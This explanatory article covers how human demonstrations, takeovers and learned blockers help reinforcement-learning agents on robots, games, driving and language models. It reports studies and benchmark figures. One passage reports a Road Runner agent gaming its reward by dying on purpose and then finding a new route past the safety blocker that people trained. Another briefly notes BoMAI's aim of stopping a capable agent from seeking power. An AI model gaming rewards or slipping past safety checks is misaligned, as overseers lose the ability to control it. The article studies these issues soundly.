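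One network trained on all eight tasks together did well on five and beat human scores on four, including Throw Across. *Unlocking the Power of Representations in Long-term Novelty-based Exploration* (2023) reported better overall results on the same tasks with another novelty bonus.

The chance of success in the ranking therefore depends on how the agent explores as well as on the task. A task that one method fails to solve in billions of steps may be solvable with another. For a simulated task, it makes sense to try a current curiosity method before spending a day recording demonstrations. This can be dangerous where a failed attempt does harm, because a curious agent may approach a hazard, such as a cliff edge, just to explore it.

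### Letting a mentor explore

In dangerous situations, a person can do the exploring. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, proposed a theoretical agent called BoMAI that works this way, and they extended the proposal in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021). Most of the design concerns how to keep a very capable agent from seeking power outside the room where it works. Its exploration rule can be considered separately:

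1. The agent keeps a list of possible models of its environment and possible policies of a human mentor, each with a probability.
2. Before each episode, it calculates how much it would expect to learn if the mentor controlled the whole episode. This *expected information gain*, IG, measures how far its probabilities would shift on average.
3. It hands the episode to the mentor with probability min(1, η × IG), where η is a constant that the designer chooses.
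4. Otherwise, it follows the plan that earns the most reward under its most probable model.

Suppose the agent gives equal probability to two models, one in which a cracked socket survives a gentle push and one in which it doesn't, and a mentor's run would show which is right. The expected gain is ln 2, or about 0.69. If η is 0.5, the probability that the mentor takes over is about 35%. If the agent is already 99% sure of one model, the gain is at most 0.056, and the probability drops below 3%.

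The proposal avoids the problem of exploring safely because the agent never has to try an unknown action merely to learn about it. Cohen and colleagues prove that the mentor's involvement fades. Since the probability p of a handover is at most η × IG, the agent expects to learn at least p × IG from the chance of a handover, which is at least p²/η. The agent's initial uncertainty is finite, which limits the total it can learn, so the expected sum of p² over all episodes is also finite. p must therefore tend to zero, but the number of requests has no cap. If p fell as 1/i⁰·⁶, where i is the number of the episode, the sum of p² would be finite, yet the mentor would still control about 98 of the first 10,000 episodes and more after that.

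The second guarantee is that, with probability 1, the agent's expected reward per episode eventually stays at least as high as the mentor's would be, to within any margin chosen in advance. Abbeel and Ng's theorem makes a similar comparison between an agent and its teacher, but it also limits the number of failures. Under the second guarantee, the agent can fall short only a finite number of times, but nobody can say in advance how many. One of those failures could be a serious accident, because in its own episodes the agent acts on its most probable model, which may be wrong about a danger it has never seen.

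The rule also has practical problems. The agent's lists must include the true environment and the mentor's true policy, which makes the lists so long that Cohen and colleagues call the computation "not remotely tractable". The rule also does little to help with rare dangers. A mentor who takes over an ordinary episode has the same one-in-10,000 chance of meeting a cracked socket as the robot does, so someone would still have to stage the situation.

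A more practical method keeps the agent close to behaviour that people have already shown to be safe. In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2014) first copy a safe but mediocre controller by storing examples of its states and actions. The agent then adds a little random noise to the copied actions to find better ones. If it reaches a state too far from every stored example, it treats the state as risky, and the original controller takes over. García and Fernández applied the method to tasks such as parking a car and hovering a helicopter.

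More noise increases the risk that the agent crashes, but without any noise it learns nothing new. With only a little noise, it searches mainly around the demonstrated behaviour, so it helps if the demonstrations include several different safe ways of doing the task. The method also needs a controller that stays safe in states outside the demonstrations, which is a strong requirement if nobody has ever visited those states.

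### Blocking dangerous actions

A person who can't perform a task well may still recognise an accident about to happen. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, used this ability to train agents on three Atari games. They labelled one outcome in each game a catastrophe. In Pong it was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, in Space Invaders it was shooting one's own barriers, and in Road Runner it was losing a life on the first level. Training had three stages:

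1. For about four and a half hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent chose a catastrophic action, the person substituted a safe one, and the agent received a penalty.
2. A neural network, the *blocker*, learned to imitate the person's decisions. Saunders and colleagues set its threshold so that it would sooner block a safe action than let a catastrophic one through.
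3. The blocker replaced the person, and the agent trained at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the blocker, agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, some deaths still occurred, but the rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

Agents playing Road Runner can earn extra points by dying at a certain moment and replaying part of the first level. An early blocker stopped the usual version of this trick, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. The blocker probably missed this because the position looked different from the others. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels in the blocker's training data, and the retrained version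 cut the average death rate by a factor of 20. When an unsafe action earns reward, exploration leads the agent to cases the blocker misses. A set of staged dangers should therefore include unusual versions of each one, especially where the reward favours it.

Penalties alone did not work as well. In a comparison, agents received a large penalty for each catastrophe after human oversight ended, but nothing blocked them, and they never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this seems to happen because the agents forget. Once an agent avoids a danger, the danger disappears from its recent experience, and later training overwrites what it learned. An agent may also lose a skill it learned from demonstrations of a rare situation, even after it seems to have mastered it, if the situation doesn't keep appearing in training.

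Blocking is expensive when danger is rare. Saunders and colleagues estimate the person's time as

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time needed to judge one observation, N is the number of catastrophic examples the blocker needs, and ρ is the number of observations per catastrophic one. For Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which comes to about four and a half hours. After the agent had learned to avoid the danger, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the person had started with an agent that careful, the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the agent has to reach many different rooms before it can fall off all their ledges, they estimate at least a year of watching.

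Staging reduces this time for the same reason it helps with cracked sockets. If one observation in ten showed an attempted catastrophe, collecting 120 examples would take 16 minutes, although the blocker might then need some extra safe examples. Saunders and colleagues recommend a similar approach, in which the agent seeks out catastrophes early, perhaps in a simulator, while a person is there to label them.

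Blocking also works only if the game is slow enough for a person to react and the accident can be avoided at the last moment. A Pong player can always move the paddle up before it enters the forbidden zone, but a player about to lose a point may have made the decisive mistake hundreds of frames earlier. To correct that kind of mistake, a demonstration needs to start well before the point is lost.

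Later work reduces human involvement further. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes a system in which a trained classifier detects unsafe states and hands control to a policy learned from demonstrations, so the agent also receives examples of how to get out of those states. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a second agent learns during training when to take over from a robot, which action to substitute and when to hand control back. A person can still step in as a last safeguard.

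### Rare scenes on the road

Companies that make self-driving cars already have many recordings of human driving, from which they can select demonstrations of rare scenes. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, tested this at Waymo with more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second scenes. Since rarity is hard to measure directly, they ranked scenes by difficulty. People labelled about 86,000 simulated scenes by whether an existing driving program had a collision or near miss, and they trained a classifier on these labels to predict the outcome for the rest.

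The choice of scenes made a large difference to behaviour cloning. A policy trained on 6.4 million unselected scenes failed, by colliding or leaving the road, in 9.74% of the hardest 1% of test scenes and 4.35% of all test scenes. A policy trained on the hardest 10%, only 400,000 scenes, failed less often on both, at 5.79% and 3.64%. Training on only the hardest 1% raised the failure rate to 7.66% on the hardest test scenes and 6.85% across all of them. That training set had just 40,000 scenes, so the policy may have had too little data as well as too little ordinary driving. Either way, the result suggests that a collection of demonstrations should not consist entirely of edge cases.

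Lu and colleagues then compared four ways of training on the hardest 10%. Closed-loop imitation runs the policy in a simulator and trains it to produce human-like drives. The reinforcement learning agents received a penalty for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the edge of the road.

| Method | Failures in the hardest 1% | Failures in all scenes | Progress along the route, compared with the human driver |
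|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Cloning and reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

In the hardest scenes, the policy that combined imitation with a safety reward failed 38% less often than the better of the two imitation methods. Across all scenes it had no advantage, and closed-loop imitation did slightly better. This fits the paper's explanation that the policy can imitate recordings where they are plentiful and still learn from the penalty to avoid unsafe behavior where they are scarce. For very rare scenes, practice with a safety reward may therefore help more than a few extra recordings. In exchange for its safety, the combined policy made slower progress.

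The other road users in the simulator repeated their recorded movements, which may make the combined policy look worse than it is. In 15 of 40 sampled failures, another vehicle hit the policy's car when it was no longer where the human driver had been, and a real driver might have braked. The ranking is also limited because it depends on the mistakes of one driving program and on the scenes people happened to record. A kind of scene that never occurred in those 100,000 miles can't appear in the hardest 1%.

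Such scenes remain difficult for driverless cars. On November 5, 2026, three driverless Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 in California, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026). Six days later the state barred the company's cars from freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports no injuries or collisions at the closure, but says the regulator cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones and a separate incident involving highway patrol vehicles. Waymo also paused its freeway service in other states. This was its second halt to freeway rides in California that year, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. To return, the company has to show that its cars can handle construction zones,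 emergency scenes and other complex conditions.

A freeway closure scores high on most of the four questions. It may be rare on any one trip, but a situation that arises once in 10,000 trips would come up ten times a day in a fleet that makes 100,000 trips a day. A mistake could kill a road worker, and competent drivers usually know what to do. However, the news reports don't explain why the cars went in. If the cars misclassified the closure as an open lane, for example, more recordings of people driving around closures might not have helped, because the cars could not have distinguished the situation from an ordinary one. Without knowing the cause, we can't say that demonstrations would have prevented the incident.

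### Where demonstrations add least

Demonstrations add little in situations the agent already meets often. In the peg example, one socket in five is slightly off-centre, so the robot practises on about 10,000 of them in 50,000 episodes. Twenty demonstrations would increase that experience by 0.2%. They could still help before the robot's first success.

Demonstrations also add less when the reward is dense, meaning that the agent gets useful feedback at almost every step, but this applies only to behaviour the reward measures. For example, an agent can learn to open a lock without demonstrations if the lock clicks for each correct switch. In Lu and colleagues' hardest scenes, reinforcement learning with a graded penalty and no demonstrations failed less often than behaviour cloning. But it completed only 71% of the route, swerved more and accelerated abruptly, because the penalty applied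 only to collisions and leaving the road.

The third poor use of demonstrations is for tasks that people do badly, such as those that are too fast for human reactions or have awkward controls. In Baseball, the keyboard and mouse made it hard for people to turn the stick, and the agents became much more efficient than their teachers. Copying such demonstrations closely would hold the agent back, but a clumsy run can still be a useful guide to exploration, as Subramanian and colleagues found with their error-prone teacher. A reasonable check is to have the person try the situation ten times before recording anything. If some attempts succeed, successful runs are worth recording for an agent that has never succeeded. If none do, the person may contribute more by blocking dangerous actions or by judging which of the agent's own attempts came closest.

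## Using demonstrations to train robots and game-playing agents

Once someone has recorded the right situations, the training method has to let the agent learn from the recordings without making it copy the person's mistakes. Methods differ in how much work the person has to do and how closely the agent has to imitate them. It makes sense to start with the simplest method and add others only when the agent keeps failing.

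### Demonstrations in the replay buffer

The simplest method leaves the learning rule alone and changes only the data. Vecerik and colleagues put their peg-insertion demonstrations in the agent's replay buffer. Several newer robot systems use RLPD (reinforcement learning with prior data), which Luo and colleagues chose because it learns from relatively little experience. It repeats these steps:

1. Draw half of the training batch from the demonstrations and half from the agent's own experience.
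2. For each step in the batch, compute the target y = r + γQ′(s′, a′). Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the current policy would take there, and Q′ is a slowly updated copy of the critic.
3. Adjust the critic Q to reduce (Q(s, a) − y)².
4. Adjust the policy towards actions that the critic values highly, with a small bonus for keeping its actions varied.

Since the demonstrations end in a reward, the critic can learn which movements lead to success before the agent has succeeded once. Drawing half of each batch from the demonstrations keeps their share of the training data constant as the agent collects its own. For example, 20 demonstrations of 100 steps each contain 2,000 steps. In a single shared buffer, they would make up 17% of the data after the agent had taken 10,000 steps of its own, and 2% after 100,000. R2D3 worked best with a much smaller demo ratio of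 1/256, but it trained for billions of steps, and a physical robot may have time for only 10,000.

The recordings don't show what would have happened if the person had acted differently, so the critic may overrate actions that nobody has tried. *DQfD* (Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations), an early method for Atari games, counters this with an extra loss on each demonstrated step:

max over a of [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, a_E)

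Here a_E is the person's action, and m(a) is zero for that action and a fixed margin for every other. The loss is zero only when the critic's value for the person's action exceeds its value for every other action by at least the margin. Suppose the margin is 0.2, the person moved left, and the critic's values are 1.0 for left and 0.9 for right. The loss is 1.1 − 1.0 = 0.1, so training pushes the two values further apart.

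This is useful if moving right is a bad idea. But if moving right is really worth 1.2, the loss rises to 0.4 as the critic's estimate approaches that value, and training pushes the estimate away again. Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, point out that such a loss can prevent the agent from improving on the person.

### Copying only the actions the critic rates higher

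Nair and colleagues kept the demonstrations in a separate buffer and added a copying loss that can switch itself off. For a demonstrated state sᵢ and action aᵢ, the loss is

‖π(sᵢ) − aᵢ‖² if Q(sᵢ, aᵢ) > Q(sᵢ, π(sᵢ)), and 0 otherwise,

where π(sᵢ) is the action the policy would take. If the person opened the gripper to 0.6 and the policy would open it to 0.2, the loss is 0.4² = 0.16, but only while the critic values the person's action more highly. Once the critic values the policy's action at least as highly, the loss is zero and the agent is free to do things its own way.

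The filter depends on the critic's estimates, which are unreliable early in training, so it may keep a clumsy action or discard a good one. In Nair and colleagues' tests, the filter sped up learning when a simulated arm had to stack three blocks, but gave mixed results on taller towers.

The copying loss made a larger difference. Without it, the agent took about twice as long to learn to stack three blocks, and it never learned to stack four. It placed one more block and then stopped, apparently because continuing might knock over blocks that were already earning reward. The buffer still contained demonstrations in which taller towers earned more, but these were not enough to get the agent to keep stacking.

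### Starting partway through a demonstration

If a simulator can return to any earlier state, training runs can also begin in the middle of a demonstration. Nair and colleagues started runs from a random state in a randomly chosen demonstration and had the agent try to reach that demonstration's final state.

This helps because the agent has to guess only one new choice at a time. In the earlier task with 20 steps and two choices at each, an agent that guesses at every step finishes about one run in a million. If it starts one step from the end, it succeeds half the time. Once it has learned the last step, it can start two steps from the end, and so on back to the beginning. At about two attempts per step, it learns the whole task in roughly 40 attempts, as long as it remembers what it has learned.

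In 2018, Salimans and Chen trained an agent on *Montezuma's Revenge* from a single human demonstration, starting it near the end of the demonstration. They moved the starting point earlier each time the agent could match the demonstration's score from there. Ecoffet and colleagues later based the second phase of Go-Explore on the same idea, using paths the agent had found itself.

The random starts that Nair and colleagues used give the agent more practice near the end of the task than it will get in normal use, and the critic's values become unrealistically high. On tasks the agent can already learn by starting from the beginning, random starts can do more harm than good.

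### Block stacking in 2017

Nair and colleagues tested the full method on a simulated robot arm, giving the agent the exact position of every block. A person in virtual reality recorded 100 usable demonstrations of stacking six blocks. They discarded more than half of their attempts because the tower fell when they let go of a block. Each training batch contained 128 demonstrated steps and 1,024 of the agent's own, a demo ratio of 11%.

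The agent also used *hindsight experience replay*, which stores each run a second time as if the state it ended in had been the goal. A failed run then becomes a successful example of reaching a different goal, which made even failed demonstrations useful. In a separate task, sliding a puck to a target, only 7 of the 100 demonstrations succeeded, but the agent still learned about twice as fast as it did without demonstrations.

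These are the success rates for stacking. The agent received the sparse reward only when every block was in place, while the stepwise reward increased with each block it placed.

| Blocks and reward | Filtered copying | Filtered copying with demonstrated starts | Cloning only | No demonstrations | Cloning, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, sparse | 99% | 97% | 65% | 0% | 65% |
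| 3, sparse | 99% | 89% | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| 4, sparse | 1% | 54% | – | – | – |
| 4, stepwise | 91% | 73% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5, stepwise | 49% | 50% | – | – | – |
| 6, stepwise | 4% | 32% | – | – | – |

The last column shows the risk of cloning the demonstrations first and practising afterwards. The policy had learned from the demonstrations, but the critic had not, and its poor estimates destroyed the copied behaviour in the first round of training. Keeping the demonstrations in every batch avoids this because the policy and the critic learn from them together.

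Starting training episodes from demonstrated states helped with the tallest towers but hurt with the shorter ones. Each method was trained only once with six blocks and twice each with four and five, so the differences at those heights are uncertain. Nair and colleagues thought stacking needed too much experience to be practical on a physical robot.

Later systems therefore had to learn much faster, and from camera images instead of exact positions. RLPD raised the share of demonstration data to one half and dropped the loss term for copying demonstrations. After that, systems began involving a person during training again.

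### Adding live takeovers

*HIL-SERL* (Human-in-the-Loop Sample-Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning), which Luo and colleagues published in *Science Robotics* in 2025, combines demonstrations with interventions on a physical robot:

1. An operator collects examples of success and failure, which train a classifier to recognise success from images. The robot earns a reward only when the classifier detects success.
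2. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations, which go into a demonstration buffer.
3. The robot practises. When it needs help, the operator takes over with a SpaceMouse, a kind of three-dimensional joystick, and then hands control back.
4. The robot's steps go into its own buffer, and the operator's corrections go into both buffers.
5. RLPD keeps training the policy on equal shares of the two.

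The policy uses a vision network pretrained on ordinary photographs, so it doesn't have to learn visual features from scratch. On tasks that involve contact, a separate low-level controller limits how hard the robot can push, which makes random actions safer.

Luo and colleagues trained robots to assemble parts of a computer, an IKEA shelf and a car dashboard, to fit a timing belt with two arms, and to flip an object in a pan. They report near-perfect success on almost all the tasks after 1 to 2.5 hours of training. A robot also learned to knock a single block out of a Jenga tower with a whip, and Tech Briefs reports that it succeeded every time. Compared with robots trained only to imitate the same amount of human data, these robots succeeded about twice as often on average and worked 1.8 times as fast.

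SERL, an earlier version of HIL-SERL, uses demonstrations but no takeovers, so comparing the two can show how much the takeovers contribute. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, gave both systems 20 demonstrations per task. After eight minutes of training on plug insertion, HIL-SERL succeeded in all 50 test attempts and SERL in none. The results were the same after 45 minutes of training on opening a drawer with a hook. On USB insertion, which was easier, HIL-SERL succeeded in all 50 attempts after six minutes, and SERL in 20 after eight.

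*UniIntervene++*, by a separate group, reports the same pattern. SERL, which was trained without takeovers, never succeeded at moving a ring or folding a towel, while HIL-SERL succeeded 83% and 75% of the time. But HIL-SERL's operator controlled the robot for 39% of training steps on the ring task and 77% on the towel task, so training on tasks like these leaves the operator very little time for anything else.

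### Learning from the moments when nobody steps in

HIL-SERL treats the steps where the person does not intervene as ordinary experience. *Expert Intervention Learning* (EIL), by Spencer and colleagues, also learns from the person's decision not to intervene, and it needs no reward.

EIL trains a function Q(s, a) that estimates the cost of an action, so in this method lower is better. The policy picks the action with the lowest cost. After each run, the steps fall into three groups, each with its own loss:

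| Steps | Desired cost | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's steps that the person let pass | At most B | max(0, Q(s, a) − B) |
| The robot's last steps before a takeover | Above B | max(0, B − Q(s, a)) |
| The person's steps | Below the cost of any other action a′ | Sum over a′ of max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)) |

B is an arbitrary threshold, which Spencer and colleagues set at 0. Suppose a small car is driving down the middle of a corridor, which the function gives a cost of 0.3. The person doesn't step in, so the loss is 0.3 and training lowers the cost. Then the car turns towards a wall, at an estimated cost of −0.2, and the person takes over. The loss is 0.2, and training raises the cost of turning towards the wall. The car learns to favour the middle of the corridor even if the person has never driven there.

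This corrects a weakness in methods that copy only the takeovers, such as *HG-DAgger*, a version of DAgger in which the person decides when to step in. A car trained this way gets many examples of swerving away from walls and few of driving normally. Spencer and colleagues show with a counterexample that it can become good at recovering and still be arbitrarily bad at avoiding situations that require recovery.

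One test compared three methods on a one-tenth-scale car that had to make a sharp right turn. Behaviour cloning still hit things after 1,680 steps of human driving. EIL stopped colliding after 311 steps of human control, and HG-DAgger after only 223. However, HG-DAgger's final policy weaved from side to side. It scored 0.0217 on a measure of abrupt steering changes, compared with 0.0135 for EIL and 0.0114 for the person. EIL's advantage over HG-DAgger in this test was therefore smoother driving, not less human work, although in simulation EIL also needed the fewest human samples.

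Only one person drove the car, and they had instructions to step in as consistently as possible. EIL's central assumption becomes risky with a less careful supervisor, because the method counts every moment of inattention as approval. In simulation, learning slowed both when the expert stepped in at the slightest error and when the expert hardly ever did.

*MILE*, a later method, also learns from both the presence and the absence of takeovers. In a test described by USC RASC, a robotics centre at the University of Southern California, a robot had to put an eight-sided block through the matching hole in a box. The robot started with no demonstrations and a policy that couldn't do the task alone. After four rounds of practice with takeovers, it succeeded 80% of the time.

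### Rewarding a correction without rewarding the mistake

In their study of when people intervene, Teegavarapu and colleagues found that corrections tend to be worse than ordinary demonstrations. Their training method, Q-OIL, from November 2026, therefore gives the agent a small bonus for the actions people use in corrections and copies those actions only lightly. It uses two critics with different targets:

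- The task critic, Q_task, has the usual target r + γQ_task(s′, a′).
- The optimistic critic, Q_opt, has the target r + b + γQ_task(s′, a′), where b is the bonus if a person controlled the step and zero if not.

The policy learns to choose actions that the optimistic critic values highly. The loss for copying the corrections has a weight of only 0.1. Both targets use the task critic for the value of the next state, so the bonus affects the corrected step but not earlier steps.

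A simple example shows what would happen with one critic. Suppose an arm jams a peg, and a person takes ten steps to free it. The arm has never succeeded, so it has earned no reward. Let γ be 0.99 and the bonus 0.1. Once the policy has learned to follow the correction, a single critic values the first corrected step at

0.1 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99⁹) ≈ 0.96.

The mistake leads directly to that step, so the critic values it at 0.99 × 0.96, or about 0.95. It values an action that avoids the jam at 0, so the agent learns to jam the peg. Even if the agent later found a safe route to a reward of 1, a state 50 steps from that reward would be worth only 0.61, and jamming the peg would still have the higher value.

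With two critics, the mistake has a value of 0, the same as the action that avoids it. The corrected step still has a value of at least 0.1 in the optimistic critic, so if the peg jams, the policy is more likely to free it as the person did.

The figures in this example exaggerate the effect. Teegavarapu and colleagues used a bonus of 0.025 with γ at 0.99, which would make the mistake worth about 0.24. In simulation, Q-OIL's success rate was stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, but a version with a single critic got worse as the bonus grew.

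Teegavarapu and colleagues argue that the bonus fades by itself, because corrected steps make up a smaller share of the data as the person intervenes less. It may not fade much in a short training run. In one of their physical tasks, people controlled 18% of training steps.

#### Results on physical robots

Q-OIL's success rates were 10 to 50% higher than those of other methods on three single-arm tasks (putting a pen in a bowl, unbuttoning a shirt and inserting a peg), and it required almost 30% less human effort. One person supervised the training, and each test had 10 or 20 attempts.

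For two harder tasks, Teegavarapu and colleagues used a pair of robot arms and a *vision-language-action model*, a large pretrained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They first trained the model on 25 demonstrations of each task, then froze it and used reinforcement learning to train a small network that adjusts the model's actions. For comparison, they trained the same system with no bonus.

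| Task | Success with Q-OIL | Success without the bonus | Steps under human control, with and without the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle in the side pocket of a backpack | 50% of 30 attempts | 0% of 30 | 18% and 25% |
| Pour coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker | 70% of 10 attempts | 30% of 10 | 11% and 24% |

The bag result is too large to be luck in the test attempts alone. The coffee result is much weaker, because a gap of at least that size would appear in about 18% of such comparisons even if the two policies were equally good. More attempts would help, but they would test the same trained policies again. Several training runs of each method would be more convincing, since training also depends on chance and on how the operator behaves.

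#### Following people where they are consistent

Q-OIL treats every part of a correction in the same way. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, start from the observation that people may be precise about some parts of a movement and careless about others. Their system also adjusts the actions of a frozen vision-language-action model. It learns to predict how a person would correct each proposed action and how much such corrections vary. It then tries to keep this measure of disagreement with the person below a fixed limit:

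ρ = average over dimensions j of ((aⱼ − hⱼ)/σⱼ)²

Here aⱼ is one dimension of the robot's action, hⱼ is the predicted correction and σⱼ is its typical variation. Suppose people's corrections to a charger vary by 1 mm in height and 10 mm sideways. If the robot differs from the predicted correction by 2 mm in height, that dimension adds 4 to the sum that is averaged over all dimensions. The same difference sideways adds only 0.04, so the robot is free to look for a better sideways position.

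With equal amounts of training data, BEE succeeded in 91.2% of attempts on average across three physical tasks and one simulated task, compared with 57.5% for RLT, which stores corrections in its buffer without weighing their consistency. With about three times as much data, RLT's success rate at plugging in a phone charger rose from 58% to 97%, which closed most of the gap with BEE. BEE still needed a lot of help on one task, aligning a piece of cloth with a frame, where a person controlled the robot for 65% of the steps.

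### Reducing the operator's part

An operator who controls half of the training steps can supervise only one robot. In 2026, several groups tried to automate the routine part of this work.

#### One demonstration as a guide rail

Liu, Yu and colleagues looked at when operators of HIL-SERL had to step in, and designed *AutoSERL* (July 2026) to do the same from a single demonstration:

1. A window slides along the demonstrated path as the run goes on. If the robot's hand is more than 2 cm from the nearest point in the window, and that point isn't behind it, a motion planner brings the hand back to within 5 mm.
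2. If the robot makes no progress near the object for 20 steps, the planner moves it to a safe point and replays the next part of the demonstration.
3. Once the robot completes a run with fewer than ten automatic interventions, this help switches off for good.

In tests without any help, AutoSERL succeeded in 50 out of 50 attempts on each of the six tasks. The table compares its training time with HIL-SERL's and shows the results SERL achieved with the same training time as AutoSERL.

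| Task | AutoSERL, minutes to 50/50 | HIL-SERL, minutes to 50/50 | SERL successes in AutoSERL's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| USB insertion | 8 | 6 | 20/50 |
| Plug insertion | 8 | 8 | 0/50 |
| Hanging up a clothes hanger | 33 | 48 | 0/50 |
| Hanging up correction tape | 25 | 60 | 6/50 |
| Hanging up a spoon | 35 | 70 | 0/50 |
| Opening a drawer | 45 | 45 | 0/50 |

The agent improved on its one demonstration, cutting a clumsy 99-step path to 54 steps on plug insertion. Switching off the help seems to matter for this kind of improvement, since a version that never did so on the drawer task reached a peak and then got worse. With the sliding window but no recovery, the robot did worse than SERL on the two insertion tasks, because the window could steer it into places where it got stuck.

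People still labelled each success by hand and chose the recovery points on the path. In the main tests, the robot and the objects started from the same positions every time, which made a fixed path an unusually good guide.

#### Detecting a stalled robot

*UniIntervene* (2026), which appeared in June, uses a trigger based on progress. A network learns from recorded successes and failures to estimate how far along the task is, as a value V between 0 and 1. The system then compares the recent gains in V with the gain it expects at each step, adds up the shortfalls and multiplies the total by 1 − V. Suppose it expects a gain of 0.02 per step, and the robot makes no progress for ten steps. At V = 0.3, the risk is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. Close to the goal, at V = 0.9, it is only 0.02. (The actual method gives older steps less weight.)

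If the risk is too high, the system searches a memory of earlier human interventions for a similar situation. It picks a good state that the robot reached later in that run, and a second policy steers the robot towards it. A person can still take over if this fails.

On five physical tasks, adding UniIntervene to HIL-SERL reduced the share of steps under human control from 34.3% to 14.6%, a 57% reduction. Average success rose from 81% to 88%, which the paper gives as an 8.6% improvement, measured relative to the original rate. With 20 test attempts per task, that is seven more successes in 100 attempts, which could easily be due to chance. The reduction in human control is much clearer, but it doesn't count the earlier interventions that supplied UniIntervene's memory, so part of the person's work was done beforehand.

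#### A second test of both

Three of UniIntervene's six authors and three other researchers tested the methods again in October 2026, for *UniIntervene++*, on five tasks with 60 attempts each:

| Method | Average success | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 84% | 54% |
| AutoSERL | 74% | 14% |
| UniIntervene | 84% | 19% |
| UniIntervene++ | 90% | 0.8% |

UniIntervene no longer had an advantage in success, but it still needed about 65% less human control than HIL-SERL. AutoSERL, which had a perfect record in its own paper, did worst. In one run, its gripper closed without catching the ring. The system returned the gripper to the demonstrated path, and the robot continued as if it were carrying the ring. The single recorded path didn't show what to do after a missed grasp.

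UniIntervene++ could reopen the gripper and try again because it also had a task program built from basic movements and estimates of where the objects were. When the researchers removed this program and kept the path correction, success fell from 88% to zero on the ring task and from 85% to zero on the towel task. The low figure for human control therefore depends on a person or coding agent preparing a program that can already do much of the task. Automatic help also controlled the robot for more than half of the training steps, so the final policy still learned from a lot of guidance.

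### Choosing a method

For a new robot task with a sparse reward, a reasonable first attempt is RLPD with about 20 demonstrations. If the task runs in a simulator, it is also easy to start some episodes from states in the demonstrations. If the robot is physical and still never succeeds, the next step is to have an operator take over during live runs, with Q-OIL's two critics if the corrections are clumsy. Automatic help becomes worthwhile when the operator keeps spending time on the same kinds of stall.

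| Method | Data needed | Best use | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLPD | 20–30 demonstrations and a reward | A first attempt at most tasks | The robot never reaches the reward by itself |
| DQfD | Demonstrations with a fixed set of actions, and a reward | Games with skilled players to learn from | The agent can't improve on the person |
| Filtered copying | About 100 demonstrations and a reward | Long tasks with imperfect demonstrations | A poor critic filters out the wrong actions |
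| Demonstrated starts | One or more demonstrations and a simulator that can return to earlier states | Very long tasks | The agent practises the end of the task too much |
| HIL-SERL | 20–30 demonstrations, a success classifier and a live operator | Precise work on a physical robot | The operator has to control half the training or more |
| Expert Intervention Learning | An attentive supervisor and no reward | Driving and similar tasks where "good enough" will do | Inattention counts as approval |
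| Q-OIL | 10–25 demonstrations, takeovers and a reward | Tasks where people's corrections are clumsy | Learning slows when the corrections are very poor |
| BEE | A pretrained robot model, takeovers and a reward | The precise final stage of a long task | Some tasks still need a person most of the time |
| AutoSERL | One demonstration, recovery points and success labels | Contact tasks with one target and a fixed start | The robot follows the path after losing the object |
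| UniIntervene | Recorded runs with earlier takeovers | Frequent stalls of a familiar kind | The memory holds nothing like the new failure |

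## Guiding language models on problems they cannot yet solve

A language model that never solves a mathematics problem has no success to learn from, just like a robot that has never inserted the peg. Demonstrations are easy to find in mathematics because people have written solutions to most competition problems, but copying them can make the model worse. Several methods from 2026 instead show the model the start of a solution and let it work out the rest.

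### Why a group of failures gives no training signal

A language model writes its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the problem plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a program compares the model's final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. An answer can run to thousands of tokens, so the reward is very sparse.

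Many of these systems use an algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which works without a critic:

1. Have the model attempt the same problem several times.
2. Score each attempt 1 or 0.
3. Subtract the group's average score from each attempt's score. The result is the attempt's *advantage*.
4. Make the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more likely, and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

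If one attempt in a group of eight is right, the average reward is 0.125, so the right attempt has an advantage of 0.875 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.125. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, even if one attempt came close.

The chance that at least one attempt in a group of n succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the success rate. With 32 attempts and a success rate of 10%, that chance is about 97%. With a success rate of 0.1%, it is about 3%, so the model would need about 32 passes through the training set, on average, before it could learn anything from such a problem.

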